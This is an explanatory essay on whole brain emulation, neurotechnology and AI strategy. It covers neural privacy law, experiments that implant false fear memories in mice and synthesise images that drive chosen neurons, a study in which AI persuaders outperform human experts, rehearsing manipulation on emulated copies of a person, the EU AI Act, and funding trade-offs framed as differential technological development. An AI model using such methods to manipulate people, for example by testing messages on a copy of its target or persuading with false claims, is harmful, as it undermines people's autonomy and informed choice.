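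These state laws offer little protection against a government. Most of them amend consumer privacy laws, which mainly regulate businesses (Collins, 2026, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). A 1988 federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, but it exempts government agencies. American police can compel a suspect to give a blood sample but not to testify, and courts haven't settled which of these a brain scan resembles. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the police may not force suspects to take polygraph or brain-based tests.

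## Could emulation research make people easier to manipulate?

Reading someone's brain activity provides information about them, but manipulating them means changing what they believe or do. Emulation research might help a manipulator by showing where to stimulate a brain, by supplying models for designing images and messages, or by producing a copy of the target to practise on. Researchers have done limited versions of the first two, mostly in animals, but nobody can do the third yet.

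### False memories in mice

To reactivate a memory, researchers first have to mark the neurons that took part in forming it. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* describes the usual method. Researchers breed mice whose neurons make a light-sensitive protein when very active, unless a drug in the food blocks it. They stop the drug just before the mouse has an experience, so the neurons active during it make the protein. Blue light can later reactivate those neurons.

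*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments that used this method to create false memories. In a later study, *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, young mice explored cage A while researchers marked the active neurons. Weeks later, the researchers put the mice in cage C and gave them electric shocks while reactivating the marked neurons. Back in cage A, the mice froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there.

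The experiment attached fear to a memory the mice already had, rather than writing a new event into their brains. Researchers can learn little about what a mouse remembers from seeing it freeze.

Researchers have also produced something like an artificial percept in mice. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* is about illusory contours, which are edges that the brain infers where a picture contains none. When researchers used light to activate neurons that respond to these contours, the mouse's visual cortex produced the activity pattern for an illusory contour with no picture present, but this doesn't prove that the mouse saw one.

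These methods don't carry over to healthy people. An attacker would have to genetically alter the victim's neurons before the memory formed, then get light into the brain. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* used two engineered viruses and found that one memory involves cells in many regions. Those cells may also change over time. According to *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, the groups of hippocampal neurons that represent a place at times 30 days apart overlap by only about 15 percent.

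People with memory implants are more exposed because they already have electrodes in their brains. But in the 2024 trial of fixed stimulation patterns, the wrong pattern worsened memory slightly more often than it improved it. Someone who hijacked such an implant could therefore disrupt a person's memory more easily than insert a specific memory. An emulation-quality scan might show where a memory is stored, but it would destroy the brain the attacker wanted to influence.

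### Images that drive chosen neurons

Pictures can also control neurons without any change to the viewer's brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, targeted neurons in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. They used an artificial vision network to predict how the neurons would respond to an image, and a program adjusted the image until the predicted response matched the one they wanted. The finished images pushed neurons beyond the activity that natural images produce. The team could also control individual neurons in a group separately, though not perfectly.

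Edgar Walker and colleagues used a similar loop in mouse visual cortex in 2019. They recorded neurons, trained a model on the recordings, used the model to design images and tested them on the same neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* checked this method by starting from each neuron's ideal image and using a model to find different images that should excite the neuron strongly. Random alterations of the ideal image were closer to it pixel by pixel but produced only 55 percent as much activity as the model's images, so the model had learned which details matter to the neuron.

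Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, made much subtler changes to ordinary photographs. They recorded a small group of neural sites, typically ten, in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which helps it recognise objects. They fitted a model overnight and showed the altered photographs the next day. If r(x) is the group's response to photograph x and δ is the change to the photograph, the change in response is

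Δ = r(x + δ) − r(x)

The program looked for changes to a photograph that would shift neural activity a long way in a chosen direction and very little in any other. One recording site fired 54 to 294 times a second for unaltered photographs, depending on the image, but averaged 514 for the altered versions. In tests with more complicated targets, the intended effect was about two and a half times as large as the side effects, though weaker than the model had predicted.

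A manipulator would find this method hard to use. The researchers needed electrodes in the monkey's brain to fit the model. The model also predicted that no single alteration would work on every photograph, so the manipulator would have to keep adapting the alteration to whatever the target was looking at.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) changed what people reported seeing without recording those people's brain activity. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, they used a vision network trained to resist small distortions and made limited changes to animal pictures. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people which of nine categories it belonged to. With the largest changes, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular wrong answer, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared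 with about 11 percent by chance. This is strong control over what people report seeing, but it is very different from changing how they vote.

Other research has targeted emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images designed to produce strong responses in models of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. *NeuroVolve* (2025) uses models fitted to individual people to design images intended to produce chosen brain responses. A strong predicted response in the amygdala isn't evidence that an image would frighten or persuade anyone.

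### Do predicted brain responses predict behaviour?

TRIBE v2, from Meta, is the most ambitious current model of how human brains respond to media. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it predicts fMRI scans from video, sound and text. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. For films and stories not in its training data, the model's predictions matched the average brain response better than most individual people's scans did. But the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't represent what people do in response.

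Its usefulness to an advertiser is doubtful so far. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) ran an earlier version on 48 YouTube videos and compared its output with the moments viewers replayed most. After they adjusted for position in the video, the correlation was 0.058, statistically indistinguishable from zero and no better than loudness alone. They suspect that a model trained to predict the typical brain averages away the differences that matter for behaviour. The version they tested also left out deep reward areas that may be important. Researchers have had more success using real scans for related tasks, such as predicting which songs become popular.

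*Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested whether TRIBE v2 could predict which short videos people would remember. It compared the model's predicted brain responses with the visual features the model calculates before predicting brain activity. The predicted brain responses did better on one set of videos (a correlation of 0.415 against 0.368) and worse on another (0.544 against 0.594). Predicted brain activity therefore carries some extra information, but a designer couldn't rely on it. Neither study tested persuasion.

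### Rehearsing on a copy

A faithful emulation would let a manipulator test messages on a particular mind. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one message in 100 would persuade the target, and a manipulator tries 500 independent messages on a perfect copy, resetting it each time so that it never becomes suspicious. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The chance depends heavily on whether the messages succeed or fail independently. If the 500 messages are variations on 50 basic ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance falls to about 39 percent.

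The effect on the real person also depends on how well results transfer from the copy. Suppose the copy responds to every message that would persuade the person, but also to a fraction e of those that wouldn't. The chance that a message which worked on the copy will work on the person is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99e)

| Failing messages that wrongly succeed on the copy | Chance that a chosen message works on the person |
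|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

Because few messages are persuasive to begin with, even small errors in the copy make it a much less reliable guide to what will persuade the person. Even so, a message that persuades the copy has a 17 percent chance of persuading the person, compared with 1 percent for an untested message. The person's mood, or anything that had happened to them since the scan, could lower the 17 percent further.

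The larger obstacle is that the scan destroys the brain, so nobody could copy a living person in detail and then use the copy against them. A manipulator could practise on a generic human emulation, but it wouldn't have the target's memories. A language model trained on the target's emails would be a cruder substitute, but people can already build one, and it would be far cheaper. At $40,000 an hour, the central estimate in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, 500 ten-minute conversations with an emulation running at human speed would cost $3.3 million.

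### AI can persuade people without a brain model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models had instructions to persuade with information, and the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

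The table compares average changes in opinion with those after a chat about a neutral topic. The AI's own effect varied slightly between studies.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

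The debaters did not close the gap with the AI, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, did not close it either.

When the AI was limited to roughly human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from delivering more information. The experiment supports this, but it changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods.

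In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who are suspicious or who are talking to a trusted friend.

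AI persuasion is already effective, so brain data would have to improve on it. If the AI persuades people by supplying more information, knowing how a listener's visual cortex responds would add little. Brain data might help more with timing, for example by showing when someone is tired or frightened, or with people who hide their reactions. To measure the benefit, researchers could compare two AI persuaders that differ only in whether they receive the listener's brain recordings. An accurate emulation of the listener could help a manipulator make a change of opinion last, since the manipulator could run the emulation for a simulated month and see whether the new opinion survived. The emulation would need working plasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience, which the first emulations may lack.

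### The emulated person as the victim

Rehearsing manipulation on a copy would be most dangerous for people who were already emulations. An attacker could copy the running program, which would avoid scanning errors and start the copy in exactly the target's current state. Results from the copy should then apply very well to the target, at least until the target had new experiences.

Whoever controlled the computer running an emulated person could manipulate them by showing them false news, impersonating their family or threatening to erase them. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's views lists editing and illegal copying among the other risks. Instead of persuading an emulation to agree to unpleasant work, an operator could reset it after every refusal and keep the version that agreed. If emulations are conscious, the versions that refused would also be victims.

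The law isn't ready for emulated people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asks whether a contract would bind both versions of a person copied after signing it. Bartlomiej Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulations depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics. That seems right, because even a kind operator could lose a copy to a thief or sell the company to someone less kind. An emulated person would need protections that don't depend on one owner, such as independent records of every copy and reset.

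### What the EU's ban covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies to systems "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone.

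The ban is narrower than it sounds because a case must meet all its conditions, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The AI must also seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An AI that used a hidden image to trick someone into a ruinous investment could fall under the ban. One that openly used accurate facts to win a £1 donation almost certainly wouldn't, even if it was far more persuasive than any human.

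DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, apply to the ban. An intelligence agency might therefore be free to rehearse manipulation on emulated copies of people. The ban doesn't cover direct brain stimulation if the device doesn't use AI, and the Act doesn't settle whether its protections for people extend to emulations. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban aren't binding.

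Rehearsal would also be hard to detect. The target could receive an ordinary email, and a regulator who read it could not tell that 499 other messages had first failed on a copy of the target.

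## How should policy judge technologies that lead to one another?

A ban on manipulation governs how people use a technology once they have it. Decisions about funding brain research come earlier, because they affect which technologies will exist and which will arrive first.

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a principle for such choices called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection is ready in time. For example, a government worried about engineered viruses could build vaccine factories now and delay the riskiest laboratory work. The philosopher Toby Ord also recommends this approach in *The Precipice* (2020), because preventing a dangerous technology altogether may be too difficult.

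The principle is simple to apply when the technologies are separate. A vaccine factory, for example, does very little to help someone design a virus. But a funder who pays for better neuron models to bring emulation forward may also bring forward brain-inspired AI, brain decoding and memory implants. Besides showing that emulation would be good, the funder has to estimate how far the money would bring each technology forward, how good or bad each of those changes would be, and their total effect.

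### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance that advanced AI turns out well depends on which kind arrives first. It is 0.5 for engineered AI, 0.7 for emulation and 0.4 for brain-inspired AI. A research programme moves one percentage point of probability from engineered AI to emulation, so the chance of a good outcome rises by

0.01 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.002

Now suppose that the same programme also moves three points from engineered AI to brain-inspired AI. The total change is

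0.002 + 0.03 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.001

The programme does harm, even though emulation is the best of the three outcomes and the programme makes it more likely.

Each point that goes to emulation gains 0.002, and each point that goes to brain-inspired AI loses 0.001. The programme therefore breaks even if it moves two points to brain-inspired AI for every point it moves to emulation. If V_E, V_A and V_N are the chances of a good outcome with emulation, engineered AI and brain-inspired AI, the break-even ratio is

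(V_E − V_A) / (V_A − V_N)

The table shows how much this ratio depends on the three guesses.

| Engineered AI first | Emulation first | Brain-inspired AI first | Points to brain-inspired AI that cancel one point to emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 |

People who agree about what the research will produce can still disagree about whether to fund it, because they may differ on how much worse brain-inspired AI is than engineered AI. If it is no worse, this kind of spillover does no harm. As 80,000 Hours notes, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds, but nobody has measured the difference.

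### The case for putting emulation first

The usual argument for promoting emulation is that people understand people better than they understand any other possible intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon says she thinks a world with emulations would probably handle the development of other kinds of AI better than ours would. She doesn't claim that emulations would be a safe place to stop. Emulated researchers could design AI faster than living ones, so a world with emulations would probably go on to develop some other kind.

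One of Salamon's reasons concerns arms races. A project that is only slightly ahead of its rivals has an incentive to skip safety work. She points out that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with that lead could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to think before anyone caught up.

Salamon's other reasons concern control. An organisation could test an emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state and then give them a narrow role in which their behaviour was predictable. She compares this to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might rule it out. Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to people who thought faster, giving them more time to keep track of dangerous AI experiments.

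Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, adds that psychology could help in choosing whom to emulate and in designing institutions for the emulations. Fast emulations could monitor later, less humanlike AI. They would also do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might rely more on theory and less on brute force to build it.

Another reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that emulation should be easier to anticipate. Researchers will probably emulate a worm and other simple animals before a person, so governments would have some warning. But AI companies would get the same warning and might respond by hiring the researchers who emulated the worm.

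The argument from speed has weakened. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that early emulations would probably be limited to about five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 years of thinking. That would still be valuable, but each emulated researcher would use thousands of chips that could run AI models instead.

Supporters have also changed their reason for hurrying. In May 2023, Allison Duettmann and Anders Sandberg chaired a two-day meeting in Oxford, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The description of Zanichelli's talk there, *What can AI do for Whole Brain Emulation*, mentions an earlier worry that the neuroscience behind emulation might boost AGI without helping safety. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) says that shorter AGI timelines have led some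 people to ask whether emulation and brain-computer interfaces could be sped up enough to change the order of arrival. This strategy is a clear example of differential technological development. But shorter timelines also make it harder to carry out, because emulation is further behind and has less time to catch up.

### Would an emulated person be safer than an AI?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is much less enthusiastic about the supposed advantages of emulation than Salamon is in her talk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he doubts that familiarity with human minds would tell us how a modified emulation would behave. Copying someone's values might also require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job. Human nature may not be a good model for something very powerful, since people are often not very nice.

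*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether even a perfect copy of a person's brain would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have spent far more effort on training and testing it. An emulated person would also live in circumstances no human has faced. An imperfect copy, with slightly wrong learning rules, might behave like someone permanently drunk.

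The point about visibility is weaker than it looks, because an emulation's operators could also record every variable, and nobody fully understands either kind of system from such records. The point about testing is stronger, because by the time anyone could emulate a person, developers would have had decades of experience with the faults of engineered AI and almost none with those of emulations.

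Emulation also carries a political risk. 80,000 Hours notes that digital people wouldn't age or die, so the values of whoever controlled them could last a very long time. An emulated dictator, or an emulated security service loyal to him, might never need to be replaced.

### The second transition

Even if emulation arrives first and goes well, someone could later build a more capable AI, and people would have to survive that transition too. Bostrom gives several reasons why the second transition might be easier. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over living people. Emulations might be better at solving the control problem (how to keep a more intelligent system from acting against its makers' interests). The project that developed emulation might also have a large enough lead to build AI without much competition. He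 concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

The invented example shows how demanding the requirement is. To justify a value of 0.7 for emulation, the two transitions together have to go well 70 percent of the time. If the emulation transition has a 0.9 chance of going well, the later AI transition needs a chance of about 0.78, compared with 0.5 if engineered AI had come first:

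0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70

If emulated researchers could raise the chance only from 0.5 to 0.6, the total would be 0.54. The programme would then do more harm than good if it moved more than 0.4 points to brain-inspired AI for each point it moved to emulation. If emulated researchers didn't improve the chance at all, the total would be 0.45, and putting emulation first would be worse than doing nothing.

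Whether emulations would help depends partly on who has them. A careful project with a monopoly could take time to work on safety, and would have little reason to rush to build AI. But if several projects had emulations, all of them could do AI research faster, including the reckless ones.

*Superintelligence 27* says Bostrom thinks promoting whole brain emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem themselves, and relatively unworried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world with several competing powers. It also makes more sense if they expect emulation and other AI to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

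Most forecasts now put AGI well before emulation, so the timing condition looks unlikely to hold. If emulation is decades behind, even a successful programme will probably only shorten the delay between AGI and the first emulation. Pessimism about control remains a more serious reason. Someone who gives engineered AI only a 0.2 chance of going well has less to lose from spillover, as the last row of the first table shows.

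Moral views can also change the answer. People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want advanced technology sooner, since it might save some of those lives. The reading-group guide points out that this reason weakens once long life becomes a realistic prospect, because people alive today would then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

### The advice from 2011

Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit concluded that humanity shouldn't speed up emulation technology. These results are compatible because the first group considered whether the world would be safer if emulation came first, while the second considered whether speeding up the research would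 make the world safer.

The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the 2011 conclusions. It estimated a roughly 14 percent chance that things would go well if engineered AI came first. It also expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation, and secondary accounts put its estimate of that at 85 percent. The deciding consideration was that a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which the group thought would make people less likely to get it right.

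In the invented example, an 85 percent estimate would count against a programme. If the points the programme moved away from engineered AI were divided 85 to 15, nearly six would go to brain-inspired AI for every one that went to emulation, which is above the break-even ratio of two. However, the estimate is about which technology will arrive first, not what an extra dollar will do. A grant for brain scanning could have a very different effect from the field as a whole.

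The published report acknowledged many shortcomings in the method for collecting the estimates and called its advice a best guess based on the considerations examined so far. The argument about time also applies at least as well to engineered AI as to emulation, and the institute accepted that humanity shouldn't accelerate engineered AI either.

Fifteen years later, the argument about time is a weaker objection to emulation. Companies now spend so much on engineered AI that an emulation programme would have trouble changing the date of AGI by more than a few days, unless it made an unusual discovery. But that spending also makes it much harder for the programme to achieve emulation before engineered AGI arrives, so both the expected harm and the expected benefit are smaller than they looked in 2011.

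### What would $100 million buy?

The 2026 memo estimates the benefit of funding emulation before AGI. It assumes that AGI comes before emulation, and that emulations matter only if governments then agree to a moratorium on more advanced AI. During the moratorium, people would use existing AI to finish an emulation in about 12 months. Earlier funding could help only by slightly shortening that project.

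The memo estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months, and it gets similar figures whether AGI is three years away or twenty. If AGI is three years away, the $100 million would be about half of all spending on emulation, but the whole field's work would save half a month. If AGI is twenty years away, the field's work would save three months, but the $100 million would be about 3 percent of the spending.

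Saving time matters only if the moratorium collapses during the time saved. Suppose that it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that the emulation takes T months and that the money saves Δ months. The chance that the money makes the difference is approximately

hΔe^(−hT)

This probability is small if the moratorium is very stable, because emulations would arrive in time anyway, or very unstable, because they would still be too late. It is highest when h = 1/T, which gives 0.9 percent for T = 12 and Δ = 0.3. The memo uses 0.3 percent because the real moratorium is unlikely to be exactly that fragile.

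| Step | Memo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that the time saved makes the difference | 0.3% |
| Chance of a moratorium in which emulations would be useful | 1% |
| Reduction in existential risk if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points |
| Total reduction in risk from $100 million | 3 in a million |

The memo estimates that spending $10 million would be about five times as cost-effective as spending $100 million, and that spending $1 billion would be about a sixth as cost-effective as spending $100 million. It concludes that $10 million might be worth spending and that $1 billion looks like a poor use of money.

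The 1 percent figure is mostly judgement. Someone who thought a useful moratorium had a 10 percent chance would get a benefit ten times as large. A bigger weakness is that the calculation counts only what the money does for emulation. Elsewhere, the memo estimates that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. If r is the increase in existential risk from reaching AGI a year earlier, the cost of that speed-up is

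(0.8 / 365) × r

This equals the benefit of 3 in a million when r is about 0.14 percentage points. If an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by more than that, the memo's figures imply that the programme does more harm than good. Many people who worry about AI would put the reduction much higher.

Both figures are rough, but comparing them shows that leaving out one effect can reverse a decision. It also shows why a programme's content matters more than its name. If a brain-mapping project did just as much for emulation but brought AGI forward by only a tenth as much, the threshold would rise from 0.14 to about 1.4 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out medical and scientific benefits, which could easily justify a mouse brain map even if it gave no protection against AI.

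### What the emulations themselves might suffer

An emulation programme could also harm the minds it creates. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on a paper by Sandberg about the ethics of emulating human and animal brains. Sandberg thinks this work raises significant ethical problems well before anyone emulates a person. He recommends assuming that an emulation might have any mental property the original had, and treating it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory would need as good a reason to cause pain to an emulated mouse as to a living one.

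The possible suffering of emulated animals is easy to overlook because software tests take little effort to repeat. If a team ran 1,000 versions of a mouse emulation for one simulated week each, and the mice were conscious, they would live through about 19 years in total. Many of the early versions would have faults that could cause distress. On the other hand, an emulated mouse might spare many living mice from experiments. Researchers could also switch off the simulated pain signals, provided they could identify them.

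The stakes would be higher with human emulations. According to the memo, training an ordinary neural network to imitate an emulated person, to make a copy that needs less computing power, might require running the original through years of experience just to produce the training data.

Protecting emulations can also conflict with limiting spillover. A project could reveal less to AI developers by leaving out lasting plasticity, but if the emulation were conscious, its makers would have created a severely disabled person who couldn't form new memories. 80,000 Hours treats the creation of artificial sentience as a separate reason for caution, even if emulation would reduce the risk from other AI.

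### Reviewing mapping and learning rules separately

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project is harmful when it has solved between 5 and 95 percent of the problem, and very helpful once it has solved nearly all of it. Most projects stop in the middle. The article compares this to AI safety research, where researchers had to learn how advanced AI might work in order to make it safe, and their public findings helped other people build it.

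A commenter who mostly agreed with *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objected that it treats all emulation research alike. He would ask what a project planned to do, and he thinks mapping whole brains could be part of emulation research and still do more good than harm. His view follows Byrnes's distinction between mapping a brain's wiring and discovering how it learns.

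A funder could use ordinary scientific review for proposals to map brains, and add an assessment of the likely effect on AI for proposals to measure lasting plasticity on a large scale. Reviewers could ask whether an AI developer could use the result without a brain map, and whether AI companies are likely to discover it soon anyway.

The boundary would be hard to enforce. A laboratory that maps many animals at different stages of training is studying learning, even if it describes the work as anatomy in its grant application. Software that traces neurons by recognising the edges of cells is a kind of AI, although it is unlikely to bring AGI much closer. Separate review would work better for large, specialised experiments than for ordinary neuroscience, where almost any laboratory might learn something about plasticity.

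### Paying in stages

Releasing money in stages, so that a funder can stop if the research starts to look dangerous, makes sense only if the early stages are fairly safe to leave unfinished. If partial results do the harm, stopping halfway is the funder's worst option.

The order of the work therefore matters. A programme that starts with brain maps and methods for testing models would produce useful scientific tools even if it ended early. Starting with learning rules could instead give AI companies a new training method without producing an emulation. Mapping first would also make a late push for emulation faster, because the wiring data would already be available when researchers discovered the learning rules.

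*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes one situation in which even a critic might find a push for emulation reasonable. If Flourish or another group had already found the brain's important algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI, an emulation project would reveal little more. A funder could pay for brain maps now, and for large-scale work on learning rules only after others had discovered most of what that work would show. The funder would have to time this well, since waiting too long would leave no time for an emulation.

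### Openness and secrecy

Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argued in 2013 that open research should make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if those computers are easy to break into. They leaned tentatively towards open science and open-source software.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that AI developers could use parts of an unfinished emulation. Secure computers wouldn't prevent this if the parts were in a published paper, but the article also doubts that a project large enough to build an emulation could keep them secret.

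These arguments concern different stages, so a publication rule could treat each stage separately. Researchers could publish brain maps, validation methods and failed tests immediately, but ask for a review before publishing a learning rule that noticeably improved artificial networks. A delay of a few months might be realistic even if permanent secrecy isn't.

Even a limited rule would have drawbacks. The dispute over Eon's virtual fly showed how much outsiders need code and methods to check a claim. Secrecy would also make it easier to mistreat emulations without anyone finding out. A public funder's rule wouldn't bind a private company, which might keep a valuable learning rule secret from its critics while using it in its products.

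### Forecasting the technologies together

To work well, all of these options need at least a rough estimate of how much a programme changes when each technology arrives. Existing surveys ask neuroscientists when emulation will arrive and AI researchers when AGI will arrive, but even perfect answers wouldn't show how much a particular programme would change those dates.

A better survey would ask the same forecasters for two sets of probabilities, one assuming the programme goes ahead and the other assuming the money goes elsewhere. These answers are invented.

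| First to arrive | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI | 95% | 92% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 4% | 6% |
| Emulation | 1% | 2% |

The programme moves two points to brain-inspired AI and one to emulation, which is the break-even ratio in the original example. The table doesn't show how much sooner AGI would arrive with the programme than without it, so forecasters should estimate that too.

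Real forecasters couldn't reliably estimate differences of one or two points, and the wording of a question can change their answers by more than that. They might do better if asked about a very large hypothetical programme, such as $10 billion for mapping alone, followed by the same amount for learning rules. The survey would cost far less than anything it helped to evaluate, and it would at least show whether people disagree about neuroscience or about the safety of different kinds of AI.

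### When to control use instead

Restricting a technology also has side effects. A government that restricted brain decoding to prevent lie detection would also slow the development of devices that let paralysed people speak. One that restricted connectomics would delay research on how brain circuits go wrong in disease. In both cases, the people who lost out might have nothing to do with the risk.

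Most of the harm from lie detection and manipulation comes from how people use a device or model, so laws can target the employer, police force or advertiser that uses it. Such laws offer little protection when the user is a dictatorship, but stopping research in one democratic country wouldn't offer much more. Knowledge of a learning rule could itself speed up AI, and nobody could take it back after publication. Controls on research are therefore easier to justify for learning rules, as long as they apply only to the few projects likely to discover one.

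### Does anyone assess these links?

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It concentrates on protecting people whose brains a device might read or alter, through principles such as mental privacy, freedom of thought and consent. A brain-mapping project could respect all of these principles and still help someone build a more powerful AI.

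Some funders have treated the link between neuroscience and AI as a reason to spend more. IARPA paid for MICrONS in the hope of improving machine learning, and Flourish's investors want brain research to produce better AI. Foresight Institute considers the order in which technologies arrive, though its workshops start from an interest in speeding up the neurotechnology. 80,000 Hours is fairly confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but it is unsure whether accelerating the technology would be good and says it knows of nobody working full time on that question.

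A public funder could start by adding two questions to the application form for large brain-mapping and plasticity projects, asking what the project would help AI developers do and how soon they would manage it without the grant.
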